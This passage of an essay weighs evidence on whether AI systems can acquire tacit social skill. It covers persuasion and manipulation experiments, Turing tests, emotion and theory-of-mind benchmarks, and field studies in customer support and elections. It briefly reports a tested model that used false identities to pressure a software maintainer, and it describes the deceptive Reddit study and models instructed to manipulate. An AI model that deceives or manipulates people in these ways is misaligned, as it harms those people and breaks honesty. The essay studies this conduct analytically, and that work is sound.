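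Some of that credit probably came from Claude's manner. It wrote about 70 words per question, while people wrote 14, and it used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely". Liu and colleagues found that these words accounted for part of its advantage, though they did not plan this analysis in advance, and counting words ignores how people use them. If the explanation is right, part of the skill can be stated as a short rule, "sound certain", which counts against claim 2. A better deceiver would also know when to drop the rule, and would give way when he could see that the other person knew the answer, to save his credibility for the next question.

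The human persuaders were ordinary online workers rather than professional swindlers, so beating them is a modest standard. The format also kept both sides from using a common method of deception, which is to be honest nine times and lie on the question that matters most. Limiting contact to text may have mattered less, since Bond and DePaulo found that hearing a speaker had no significant advantage over reading a transcript.

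### Whether manipulative tactics work

Besides lying, a persuader can try to make someone feel guilty or rushed. Google DeepMind tested whether its model Gemini 3 Pro used such tactics and whether they worked. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. A third read one-sided information on cards. The others chatted with the model, which had the hidden goal of steering them towards one option. For half of these participants, the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other half, they specified no tactics and told it not to deceive. Afterwards, participants rated their opinion again and could act on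 it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The funds, supplements and charities were invented.

Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulation, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. But the instructions did not make the tested model significantly better at changing opinions or getting people to act on policy questions. With or without them, it did better than the cards.

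The results on money and health were less uniform. When instructed to manipulate people, the model more often strengthened opinions about the funds that they already leaned towards, but it was not significantly better at reversing opinions or getting people to invest. It reversed more opinions about supplements with the instructions than without them. The researchers counted the tactics only in the policy conversations, so they cannot say whether the model used more of them where the instructions helped.

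People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so where it disparaged a group of people or made them doubt whom and what around them they could rely on. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. A model may also appeal to guilt because someone is already refusing, so the appeal may not have caused the refusal. The random assignment of instructions provides better evidence, and it suggests that a model's attempts to manipulate are a poor predictor of its success.

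This mildly supports claim 2. The researchers could name and define the tactics, and the model could carry them out, but in most comparisons this did not produce more influence. The case resembles that of Ryle's chess player, who could recite every maxim and still not see which one fitted the position. The tactics may also simply be weak against strangers who can finish a chat and forget about it. Guilt, for example, probably works better when a parent uses it on a son than when a chatbot uses it on someone testing an investment website.

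People in India also responded significantly differently from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants strengthened their opinions less but were more likely to sign, seek advice or give up money. A persuader who judged progress by people's stated beliefs would therefore have misread them. This fits Collins's point that social knowledge is local, although the differences may also come from how each country's participants saw the task or valued the bonus.

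The studies compared the model with a set of cards, so they provide little evidence about how it compares with a manipulative person. The cards about supplements were invented focus-group reviews and were unusually effective, which may partly explain why the model did worst on that topic. Akbulut and colleagues tested only text and list companionship and romance among the settings that still need study.

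### Trust that takes longer to build

People have little time to form an attachment during a quiz or a chat about investments. In romance-baiting, by contrast, a fraudster spends weeks or months winning a victim's romantic or platonic trust before taking large sums through a fake investment. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), criminal groups staff these operations with trafficked or coerced workers, who manage dozens of conversations at once.

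The existence of this workforce is slight evidence against the idea that winning trust takes a rare gift that can't be taught. Coerced workers are probably not all exceptionally charming, and nobody can give much attention to dozens of people at once. If they succeed anyway, either an organisation can teach much of the work or it contacts so many people that the work needs very little skill.

The researchers compared a language-model agent with human operators in longer relationships. They asked whether the agent could pass as a person and gain emotional trust, and whether people would trust it more than a human operator and do more of what it asked. Participants did not know they might be talking to a program, unlike users in research on companion chatbots, who generally do know and may want different things from it.

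The comparison is mainly relevant to claim 3. Facts do little to make a stranger feel close to someone, so a machine that does this as well as a person must have learned something other than how to present evidence. Whether participants do what their partner asks is the better of the two measures, since people may call someone trustworthy out of politeness. But no ethical study can take its participants' savings, and someone who agrees to a harmless request might still refuse to hand over a pension.

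Human operators are also a limited standard for courtship. A machine that matched them could replace a worker typing messages, which is a smaller achievement than matching someone with a gift for making others fall in love. Text suits the fraud because it lets the operator avoid being seen. Two people who hope to live together still have to get along in person, which is harder, and the speed-dating study suggests that even a great deal of written information about them would not predict what happens when they meet.

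## Tests of reading social cues and of passing as human

In tests of reading social cues, machines do much better when a person has described the scene for them than when they have to pick out the cues themselves. If a woman tells a friend that her boss went red and left the room, the friend only has to decide whether he was angry or embarrassed. Someone in the room would also have had to notice the colour of his face among everything else that was going on.

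### Written tests of emotion

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five published tests to six language models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took every test ten times. One question asks whether Alfonso, whose unpleasant supervisor leaves, is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Another asks what to do when a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your next meeting.

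| What the test asks | Models' score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| What someone in a bad situation should do | 78% | 52% |
| What someone is feeling, or what caused the feeling | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions a longer description shows | 85% | 67% |
| How to think about your own setbacks at work | 86% | 56% |
| What to do about a colleague's or client's emotion | 75% | 45% |

The human scores came from the tests' original publications, where most of the participants were students. When Schlegel and colleagues gave the tests, two of them shortened, to 467 British and American adults, the average was 62%. The models' lead is therefore a bit smaller than in the table, but still large. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar advantage.

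The models may have seen some of the questions in training, since three of the tests are available online. But they scored highest on the test about setbacks at work, whose questions are under copyright. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions that people found about as hard overall as the originals, and raters thought 88% of its scenarios were not very similar to any existing one. Memorized answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the result.

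The scoring is a better reason for doubt. The right answers came from experts or psychological theories. For the test about other people's emotions, they came from a theory of conflict management that specifies when to give way, collaborate, compromise, compete or avoid the issue. A person with good judgement loses points whenever she departs from the theory, which was probably in a model's training data. The tests also cover only the parts of emotional skill for which somebody could state a right answer. Two of them come from a set of four, and Schlegel and colleagues did not use the test in that set that measures how well people recognise emotions from nonverbal cues.

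### Keeping track of what others know

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to infer what other people believe, know or want. The best-known test for children is a story about two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child must say where Sally will look for it. Language models can answer such questions, but they have trained on many versions of the story. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a problem of construct validity, because a test that measures an ability in people may measure something else in a machine. The 2024 models GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance on difficult stories about beliefs that researchers found through a systematic search.

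*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions across 46 kinds of task. The best models of late 2025, such as GPT-5.1, got more than 80% right, compared with 45–55% for the Llama-2 models of 2023. Most models scored between 80% and 95% on emotions, desires and indirect speech, such as remarking on the temperature to get someone to close a window. On questions about what another person can perceive, the median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that something about the wrong answers led the models to choose them, perhaps that they described the scene from the wrong person's position.

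These figures do not show how well an ordinary person would do, because trained annotators and experts decided the right answers by agreement. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without working through the problem first, which may have lowered their scores.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) replaced stories with a game. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word without communicating. Suppose one is a nurse and the other is a sailor, and the words are "bandage", "anchor", "uniform" and "house". Each player knows how much the other has been told.

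- If they know each other's professions, both should choose "uniform", which suits both jobs.
- If only the nurse knows her partner's profession, the sailor can do no better than "anchor", so she should choose it too.
- If neither knows, both should choose "house", because it has nothing to do with either job.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always made the expected choices when at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one knew, most of the other 13 models succeeded in about 20–30% of games. The usual mistake was for the nurse to choose "bandage" or "uniform", as if the sailor knew her profession. When neither knew, even Gemini struggled unless the researchers told it to think about what its partner knew.

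A negotiator needs this ability to remember that the other side cannot see her limit. However, Gemini had written the word lists itself, which may have helped it see which word was meant to suit both players. Rocca and colleagues also compared the models with what a rational player would do, and people might not always choose "house" either. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions a benchmark that compares models with people, in which models playing a role state their thoughts before they speak. Even strong models did worse than people, especially at understanding false beliefs.

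### What the description leaves out

A written test of social skill may be hard and still leave out the hardest part, which is noticing what matters. In the question about a colleague who "starts crying", the test writer had already picked out the important fact, put it into words and left out the rest of the office. The test writer also listed a few possible responses, one of which was right. A model that answers correctly has shown that it knows what follows from an explicit description, but not that it would notice a colleague trying not to cry.

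The objection is weaker for written conversations. If someone replies "fine" to a long apology, nobody has interpreted the reply for the reader, and a model sees the same text a person would. The objection applies fully to anything that people normally see or hear. An experiment with videos gives some idea of how much the describer contributes.

### Watching people interact

In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) at Johns Hopkins University tested more than 350 AI models on 250 three-second clips of people in activities such as chatting or skating together. At least ten people had rated each clip on several scales, including how much the people in it were communicating or acting together and how pleasant the scene was.

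Most of the models were built to process images and could not answer questions, so the researchers recorded each model's internal activity for 200 of the clips and fitted a formula to predict people's ratings from it. They then compared the predictions for the other 50 clips with people's ratings. Many vision models predicted ratings of the physical scene, such as how large it was, about as well as people agreed with each other, but predicted ratings of actions and social interaction poorly.

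The best predictions of every social rating came from language models that never saw the clips. They received one-sentence captions written by people who had watched the clips and been asked to describe the actions and interactions. Some of these models were very simple by current standards, such as GPT-2 from 2019, and shuffling the words of a caption mostly made no difference. If a weak model can beat several hundred vision models using a jumbled sentence, the caption writers must have done most of the interpreting, for example by recognising that two people were talking. Even with the captions, most language models predicted the ratings less well than people agreed with each other.

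The experiment was not a fair test of the best AI available, even in 2025. Marketplace's *AI can't read the room* (2025) notes that the experiment left out some of the latest models. Only eight models processed video. For the image models, the researchers averaged the activity from seven frames. This discarded the order of events, which is needed to tell whether someone is leaning in or away.

*Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026) tested whether newer models that take both video and text could predict from video whether people would interact with a robot. It used the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect performance and is high only if a judge catches most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. Five people averaged 0.77, and the best scored 0.90. The models did worse, which the researchers attribute to difficulty in combining cues about time, space and social behaviour. When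 people saw only a moving stick figure, they averaged 0.57, which was still better than any program trained on such figures.

The gap had therefore not closed on this task, though five people are a small sample and some of the models were tiny. The gap may be narrower for naming emotions. Schlegel and colleagues cite a 2018 article for the claim that programs already recognised emotions from video, sound and text as accurately as people. Both findings can be true, because labelling one person's expression is simpler than working out what two people are about to do. Matching people at recognising emotions may also be a modest achievement if faces show little of what people feel.

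### How much a face reveals

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The researchers coded the movements in each face and looked for patterns that matched 13 categories of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. Observers also judged the same face differently when they knew the scenario. If trained actors trying to show emotions do not express most of them consistently, a car seller trying to hide an emotion probably reveals even less.

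According to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, jealousy, envy and regret appear to lack a distinctive expression, so recognising them may depend on context. The article argues that whether an emotion has an expression depends on whether showing it benefited our ancestors. For example, showing one's children fear of a dangerous animal is useful, but letting a rival see one's envy is less so.

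*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) gives more reason for optimism. The researchers recorded thousands of reactions to 2,185 emotionally evocative videos in North America, Europe and Japan. People's combined expressions predicted the average feeling about a video very accurately, and facial movements had largely the same meaning across cultures. But individuals varied a great deal.

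These results can be reconciled because averaging across many faces removes most individual differences. Suppose a feeling varies from one video to the next with a standard deviation of 1, and each person's face adds unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between one face and the feeling is then 1/√(1 + 3²), or about 0.32. Averaging 100 faces cuts the unrelated variation to 0.3, and the correlation rises to 1/√(1 + 0.3²), or about 0.96. Averaging can therefore help a film studio studying an audience, but not a negotiator reading the one person in front of her.

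This limits how well people or machines can read strangers' faces, much as weak cues limited the people who tried to catch liars. A machine that cannot see its customer may therefore be at less of a disadvantage than we would expect. People who know each other can do better, since a wife can learn what her husband's face does when he is annoyed, even if nobody else's does the same. The limit also applies more to hidden feelings than to visible behaviour. The people who rated the Johns Hopkins clips agreed closely about what they saw, so the clips contained social information that the models failed to extract.

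### Passing as human

In the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. There are no faces or voices, and the machine has to respond to whatever the interrogator says instead of choosing an answer from a list. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games with 126 students from the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers. The interrogator talked to both the person and the machine at once for up to five minutes.

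The researchers gave some models only background information and brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also told others to adopt the persona of a shy, slightly nerdy 19-year-old who likes video games. These models were told to leave out full stops at the end of sentences, keep most replies under five words, use a little slang and not pretend to know much. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

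| System | Picked as the human by students | By online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with the persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times out of four. The written instructions doubled its success rate, so people can write rules for part of what makes someone seem human. This counts against a strong form of claim 2, that nobody can state sufficient rules. But Llama did much worse with the same instructions, and they would be useless to a program that could not already hold a conversation. Jones and Bergen had also found the persona by testing five prompts on seven models, rather than by working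 out in advance what would seem human.

The persona also made the model's task easier. A bored teenager who gives very short answers leaves an interrogator little to judge, and nobody expects him to be perceptive. Jones and Bergen reply that stylistic tricks cannot explain the whole result, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in every game. That is a good reply if interrogators could recognise a real person, but many seem to have relied on mistaken ideas about machines. Some judged ELIZA to be the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. People who used chatbots every day were no better at identifying the human.

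Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried to make the model abandon its instructions, but few did. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches. Some interrogators explained their choice by saying they could "just tell". People often describe tacit knowledge this way, whether or not they have it.

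*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar result from a later test in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. That is close to guessing, although with only 33 decisions, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to nearly 70%. Older systems had been easier to detect. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model, and recognised the models 60% of the time.

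### Whether this meets Collins's standard

Rapaport (2026) observes that people still disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test. Turing left many of the rules open, including who the judges should be. The choice of judges matters a lot to Collins, who treats fluent conversation as evidence of collective tacit knowledge. He compares a fluent speaker to a thermometer in a liquid, because a speaker's language belongs to the surrounding society just as the reading belongs to the liquid and changes with it. He concludes that a test based on language alone can be an excellent test of human-like intelligence, so he cannot easily dismiss Turing test results on the grounds that the machine only typed.

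Collins can object that the test was too easy. He thought a "severe" Turing test would defeat such machines, and five minutes of small talk with a stranger is not severe. In his own Imitation Games, the questions come from people who know the group and want to expose an outsider. The San Diego students came closest to such questioners, because they could ask about campus life and the latest slang. They did somewhat better than the online workers but still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student 69% of the time.

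Jones and Bergen gave the models news from after their training ended and, for the student games, information about the current psychology courses. Collins could also reply, in his terms, that somebody wrote the temperature on the thermometer by hand. This reply has some force, since someone who lives in a society picks up such changes without a briefing. But people also learn the news and their course lists by reading them, and a model with internet access could look up both.

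The success of strange remarks also fits what Collins and Thorne call overshadowing, in which a settled body of text is so dominant that a model misses a small change that makes the usual answer absurd. When an interrogator says something no one has written before, the model has no such text to rely on. Collins and Thorne also hold that the intelligence lies in the people who wrote the text. Even if those people deserve the credit, a machine that gets all its social knowledge from them can still use it on the person it is talking to.

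So the results fall short of Collins's standard, although they contradict the weaker expectation that a machine outside society would be detectable in ordinary conversation. A severe test would use questioners from one small trade or village, pay them for every machine they caught and give them an hour. The model's briefing would contain only what a newcomer could read, and its human rival would be a stranger to the questioners who had lived among similar people for years.

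## Evidence from systems in use

Customers, voters and strangers on the internet are often busy or suspicious, and unlike the paid participants in most experiments, they have no reason to stay until the end. A skill that matters in the laboratory may therefore make little difference in practice.

### An assistant trained on the best workers

Customer support is a social job. Agents have to work out what has gone wrong from a confused description and keep an annoyed customer calm while they fix it. The job also has unusually good records, because the firm can keep every word when agents work by chat. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, examined 3 million chats by 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, at a company that sells business software to small American firms. The company gave 1,636 of the agents an AI assistant, mostly in the autumn and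 winter of 2020–21.

The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early large language model. Its developer trained it further on past chats labelled by outcome, giving extra weight to the best agents' chats. The developer also trained it to prefer empathetic replies. This training did not require the best agents to explain what they did. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents followed about 38% of its suggestions.

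Because agents received the assistant at different times, the researchers could compare each agent's improvement with that of agents without it over the same months. On average, the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, from 1.97 to 2.27. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%. The most skilled fifth did not get significantly faster, and they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and left customers slightly less satisfied. Less experienced agents also gained more. New agents who had the assistant from the start solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

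We would expect this pattern if the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who had little to learn from it because they already had those habits. Some of the weaker agents seem to have learned them. When the software broke down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished their chats faster than they had before they got it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that breakdowns were rare and the estimates are noisy. The weaker agents also began to write more like the stronger ones. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61.

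The researchers have become more cautious about calling this tacit knowledge. In the abstract of their first version, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in 2023, they wrote that the model spreads "the potentially tacit knowledge of more able workers". They left this out of the abstract of the November 2024 version, and in the text they call the comparison of messages "only suggestive", because the topics of the chats may have changed too.

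Some of what the assistant passed on was explicit knowledge, such as links to the right documents, which save time regardless of an agent's social skills. The assistant shortened chats by about 14% for moderately rare problems and by about 10% for the most common ones, which suggests that it often supplied a fact the agent lacked. The best agents' habit of asking more questions before offering a solution is also easy to state. Managers could have taught it, but they often just told agents to work faster.

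Other gains look more social. Customers became noticeably politer, and their requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. Better English may have contributed, and customers' survey ratings did not change on average. Still, the model learned from records to produce replies that made agents more effective with people. This is evidence against claim 3, that no machine can acquire the skill even by learning.

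Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* argues that AI can use tacit knowledge only after someone has put it into words. The support assistant is a counterexample, because it learned from replies that agents had typed without explaining their reasons. The commentary's evidence comes from 102 randomised trials of programmes that help people find work. Features such as mentoring, a programme's length and the state of the economy explained only about 30% of the variation in results. The rest might include the know-how of the people who ran the programmes, but it also includes chance and anything else that nobody measured. The argument is more convincing for work that leaves no record. A good job counsellor may do most of her work in unrecorded conversations, which a model can't learn from.

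A second field study suggests that an AI assistant can improve customers' impressions of a service without solving more of their problems. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with Alibaba, which gave randomly chosen customer service agents on its shopping site Taobao an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. These agents worked faster and customers rated them higher, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

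The best fifth of Alibaba's agents did worse with the assistant, receiving lower ratings and more repeat contacts from customers. The researchers think it disrupted how these agents divided their attention, because they handled several chats at once and began to leave each customer waiting longer. Blind trust is an unlikely explanation, since these agents used the assistant less than others did and were more sceptical of it. They apparently had a way of working that the assistant did not supply and even hindered. This is limited evidence that the assistant lacked a skill, but it does not show that no machine could learn it, because the assistant only helped with the opening of each chat.

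### The missing effect on elections

In both workplaces, the customer wanted help and started the conversation, whereas a political campaign has to approach people, who often would rather not talk. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI was changing minds in these conditions and found almost none.

Tadepalli's main example is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. They lost heavily. Effective late advertising should have made them beat their polls, but in key races the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli also mentions foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread,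 and many wrote replies to their own posts because nobody else replied.

The advertisements are little evidence of conversational skill, because voters can't discuss their doubts with an advertisement, whether or not it was made with AI. Text conversations with chatbots are a better test. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to a chatbot, but 10–20% of those who did kept the conversation going for an hour or more. The conversations in which AI beat elite debaters typically lasted 14 minutes, although people answering texts probably do other things between messages.

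Suppose the chatbot moved everyone who replied by 4 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as chatbots moved Trump supporters in the American election experiment. Averaged over everyone the campaign targeted, the effect would be 0.017 × 4, or about 0.07 points. If a third of it remained after a month, the average would be about 0.02 points. No poll could detect either effect. The lack of a visible swing is therefore evidence against AI that reaches and persuades most voters, but it is compatible with AI that is as persuasive as in the laboratory and talks to very few people.

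In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) distinguishes four levels of persuasive ability: the typical person; the typical professional at their own job; the very best people, such as Bill Clinton talking to voters; and anything clearly better than that. Linch's best guess is that AI is currently somewhere between the first two levels. Linch places it lower than the experiments alone would suggest because he gives more weight to the apparent lack of effects in the world and counts a wide range of abilities as persuasion, including building relationships and inventing ideologies.

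That ranking partly confuses skill with opportunity. A canvasser who is good on a doorstep will still persuade nobody by text if nobody opens her messages. Linch has a stronger case for doubting how far the donation experiment generalises. Participants gave away only fractions of a pound, and a chat that persuades someone to give 20 pence may not persuade him to give £200.

### Possible reasons for the gap

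Simon thinks the difficult part of persuading people is getting their attention. The reply rates and costs support him. He cites an estimate that a language model costs $48–75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A model can write almost for free, so if writing were the main expense, the saving should be much larger. Being limited to a single post instead of a conversation matters less than getting attention. In the large British experiment, conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than single messages, so a message that people read had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

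But getting attention can also be a social skill. A good street fundraiser knows which passers-by to approach and what to say before they look away. The 1.7% reply rate would be evidence that AI lacks this skill only if skilled people got more replies when texting similar voters, and Tadepalli doesn't make that comparison.

Lack of trust is a less convincing explanation than it first seems. Help Net Security's *The script, not the voice, is what makes AI voice phishing work* (2026) describes an experiment in which 4,100 Americans heard recorded scam calls made by people or by AI voices. Listeners identified 70% of the AI voices as artificial but also took about two thirds of the human callers for machines, so they were suspicious but not very good at telling the two apart. Those who recognised an AI voice could still go along with the request. How human a caller sounded had no separate effect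 once the researchers accounted for how persuasive, trustworthy and pleasant the caller seemed.

Only 6.5% of listeners said they would comply with a caller posing as a relative in trouble, though about 30% more said maybe. These listeners were judging recordings of someone else's call and had nothing at stake. The link between persuasiveness and compliance may also be partly circular, since people who intend to say yes will naturally describe the caller as persuasive.

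Trust may also matter in another way if people resent the contact itself. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most experiments make people read the message and do not examine whether they consider AI outreach legitimate. A campaign could win over a few of those who reply and annoy many more who do not, which a study that followed only the conversations would miss.

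Most experiments also leave out repeated contact. A friend who brings up the same subject every month has more chances to persuade than a chatbot that gets one conversation. How much repetition helps depends on how fast the effect fades. Suppose each conversation adds 4 points and a third of the total remains a month later. With one conversation a month, the effect just after the latest one is 4 + 4/3 + 4/9 and so on, which never exceeds 6, so repetition alone would add at most half of the first conversation's effect. It would add more if growing trust made later conversations more persuasive than the first.

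Unlike participants in the laboratory conversations, voters in an election hear both sides. Even people who are supposed to be good at persuasion struggle to change voters' minds. Sarah Stein Lubrano's *What Actually Changes People’s Minds About Politics* (The New Republic, 2026) describes research in which public opinion shifted very little the day after a political debate. Successful politicians have more practice at winning people over than almost anyone. If they barely move opinion either, a chatbot's failure to do so is weak evidence that it lacks a skill they have.

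Campaigns have also made little use of what the experiments found. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* quotes a consultant who thinks they are "still very much in the experimental stage". One Democratic firm sent more than 3 million texts, which led to about 35,000 conversations. If one in 25 of those voters changed their intended vote, as in the American experiment, that would be about 1,400 people across many races. The firm trained its AI to imitate deep canvassing, which did worse in the laboratory than simply telling a model to be persuasive. A company it works with also restricts its chatbots to material the campaign supplies, to keep them from saying something embarrassing. This removes most of the large store of facts that seems to have given AI its advantage over the debaters.

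We may also be missing real effects. Ballots are secret, and reports on influence operations cover only those that someone detected. The UK AI Security Institute, which conducts some of the largest experiments on persuasion, describes the real-world impact as uncertain. But poor measurement can only hide small or scattered effects. If chatbots could reliably change most voters' minds, election results would show it.

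That leaves the possibility that AI lacks some tacit skill that people use outside the laboratory. A field trial could distinguish this from most of the other explanations. A campaign could randomly divide a large number of voters into three groups. An AI would text the first group, experienced canvassers would text the second, each writing their own opening message, and the third would get no messages. For comparison, some of the people who replied would get a conversation about another topic. Researchers would then survey the opinions of all three groups, including people who never replied.

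| Main reason for the gap | What the trial should show |
|---|---|
| Attention | Few people reply to either, but those who do change their minds about as much as in the laboratory |
| Trust | Both do much better when they write on behalf of a group the voter belongs to |
| Repeated contact | Effects grow over several conversations |
| Competing messages | Effects are smaller where the other side campaigns hard |
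| Little use so far | The total effect grows in line with the number of voters contacted |
| Poor measurement | Contacted voters change their minds, although polls show no swing |
| Missing tacit skill | Canvassers get more replies than the AI or change more minds |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The evidence so far favours attention and little use, mainly because so few voters have talked with a campaign's AI. Only a direct comparison between machines and skilled people could rule out missing tacit skill.

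### The Reddit experiment

The closest thing to such a comparison was an unethical study on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Researchers from the University of Zurich had AI join these discussions through anonymous accounts without telling the forum's users. According to Linch, the accounts changed people's minds at a rate in the 98th percentile of real users. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash in 2025 and did not publish it.

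The users had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and the accounts lied to them about sensitive subjects. One posed as a rape victim, one as a trauma counsellor and another as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. This was manipulation on Simon's definition, since it relied on deceit. The deceit also makes the result hard to interpret, because readers may have been persuaded by the arguments or by the belief that the writer had lived through what he described. Other researchers cannot easily check which, because the study did not go through peer review.

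Even so, the result counts against the simple claim that AI persuades only in laboratories. Nobody paid the forum's users to read the messages, they could leave at any time, and other people's replies competed with the AI's. In a related OpenAI test, contractors rated written arguments, and GPT-4o placed at about the 78th percentile. The AI on Reddit placed at the 98th, so AI apparently did better among real users. However, the two tests measured different things, and the Reddit accounts could invent a personal history to suit each discussion.

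People who post on the Reddit forum have asked for counterarguments and expect to read them, unlike people who receive a text from a campaign. A strong effect on Reddit and a weak one in elections is therefore what we would expect if getting attention were the main obstacle. If AI mainly lacked tacit skill, it should have done badly on the forum too, unless the skill it lacks is the one needed to get people to listen.

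### Attachment without a campaign

Companion chatbots do not have to seek attention, because their users come to them and keep coming back. Some people have also become attached to ordinary assistants. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost something like a friend, and the company soon restored the model for paying customers. These users knew they were talking to a machine, so people can become attached without being deceived, even to a partner that has no face and has never met them.

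This is some evidence against claim 3, at least for skills that have more to do with affection than argument. No programmer could have written down a set of rules for becoming someone's friend. But people also grow fond of boats and characters in novels, so attachment doesn't always require much skill from its object. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so if it charmed only one in a thousand, it would still have hundreds of thousands of devoted admirers. A person in love usually wants to win over one particular person, which is much harder than being available to everybody and keeping those who respond.

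Attachment also differs from influence. Someone may talk to a chatbot every night and still ignore its advice about work. To measure how much influence attachment gives a chatbot, researchers would have to compare how often attached users and new users follow the same suggestion. They would also have to account for the possibility that people who already like taking advice are more likely to get attached.

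### A maintainer who refused

A system can also try to influence someone in order to complete its task. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model under test had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a program, but the maintainer refused.

Unlike the models in most persuasion experiments, this model dealt with someone who had a job to do and good reason to be careful with strangers. One refusal is not enough evidence to judge how often such an attempt would work, or whether a skilled human impostor would have done better. But it shows that a model can try to deceive people without being able to succeed, much as Gemini's manipulative tactics often did not increase its influence.

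A system that can approach many people might need only a low success rate, like a man who follows a pick-up manual. But maintainers talk to each other, and a warning from the first few would make the rest harder to fool.

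## Arguments about more capable systems: practice, feedback and ceilings

More capable successors to the model that failed to fool a software maintainer will not necessarily be better at fooling people. A system can run a program thousands of times a day and learn from each failure, but finding out whether a customer would have stayed if the system had been more polite is much harder.

### Practice at influencing people

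Language models learn about people mainly from text and from ratings of their replies. A sceptic can object that this training includes almost no practice at influencing anyone. It may teach a model to predict what people will do, but not what they would do if the model spoke to them differently. To teach that, developers would have to hire a great many people for the model to practise on, or find a cheap substitute. If hiring people is extremely expensive and the substitutes are poor, even very advanced systems may have weak social skills.

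Predicting what people will do is different from knowing how to influence them. In an invented example, a telephone company's records show that customers who received a discount offer cancelled more often than others. A model trained on the records can correctly predict that a customer with an offer is likely to leave. But the records don't show that discounts drive people away, because staff offered discounts mainly to customers who already sounded ready to leave.

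Records of typed conversations leave out less. A transcript contains nearly everything the writer of a reply knew about a stranger, so a model can compare different replies to similar messages. On the telephone, the staff may have reacted to a tone of voice that the records don't preserve. Models have also matched elite debaters at equal length and speed, although their developers had mostly trained them for other purposes, so the models must have learned something about influencing people without much deliberate practice.

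How much practice a persuader needs depends on how noisy the results are. Suppose she wants to know which of two tactics works better and tries each in *n* conversations. If people's responses have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*). She has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level if *d* is about 2.8 standard errors, which requires about 16*s*²/*d*² conversations per tactic. The following numbers assume that *s* is 20 points on a 0–100 scale.

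| Real difference between the tactics | Conversations per tactic | Conversations in total |
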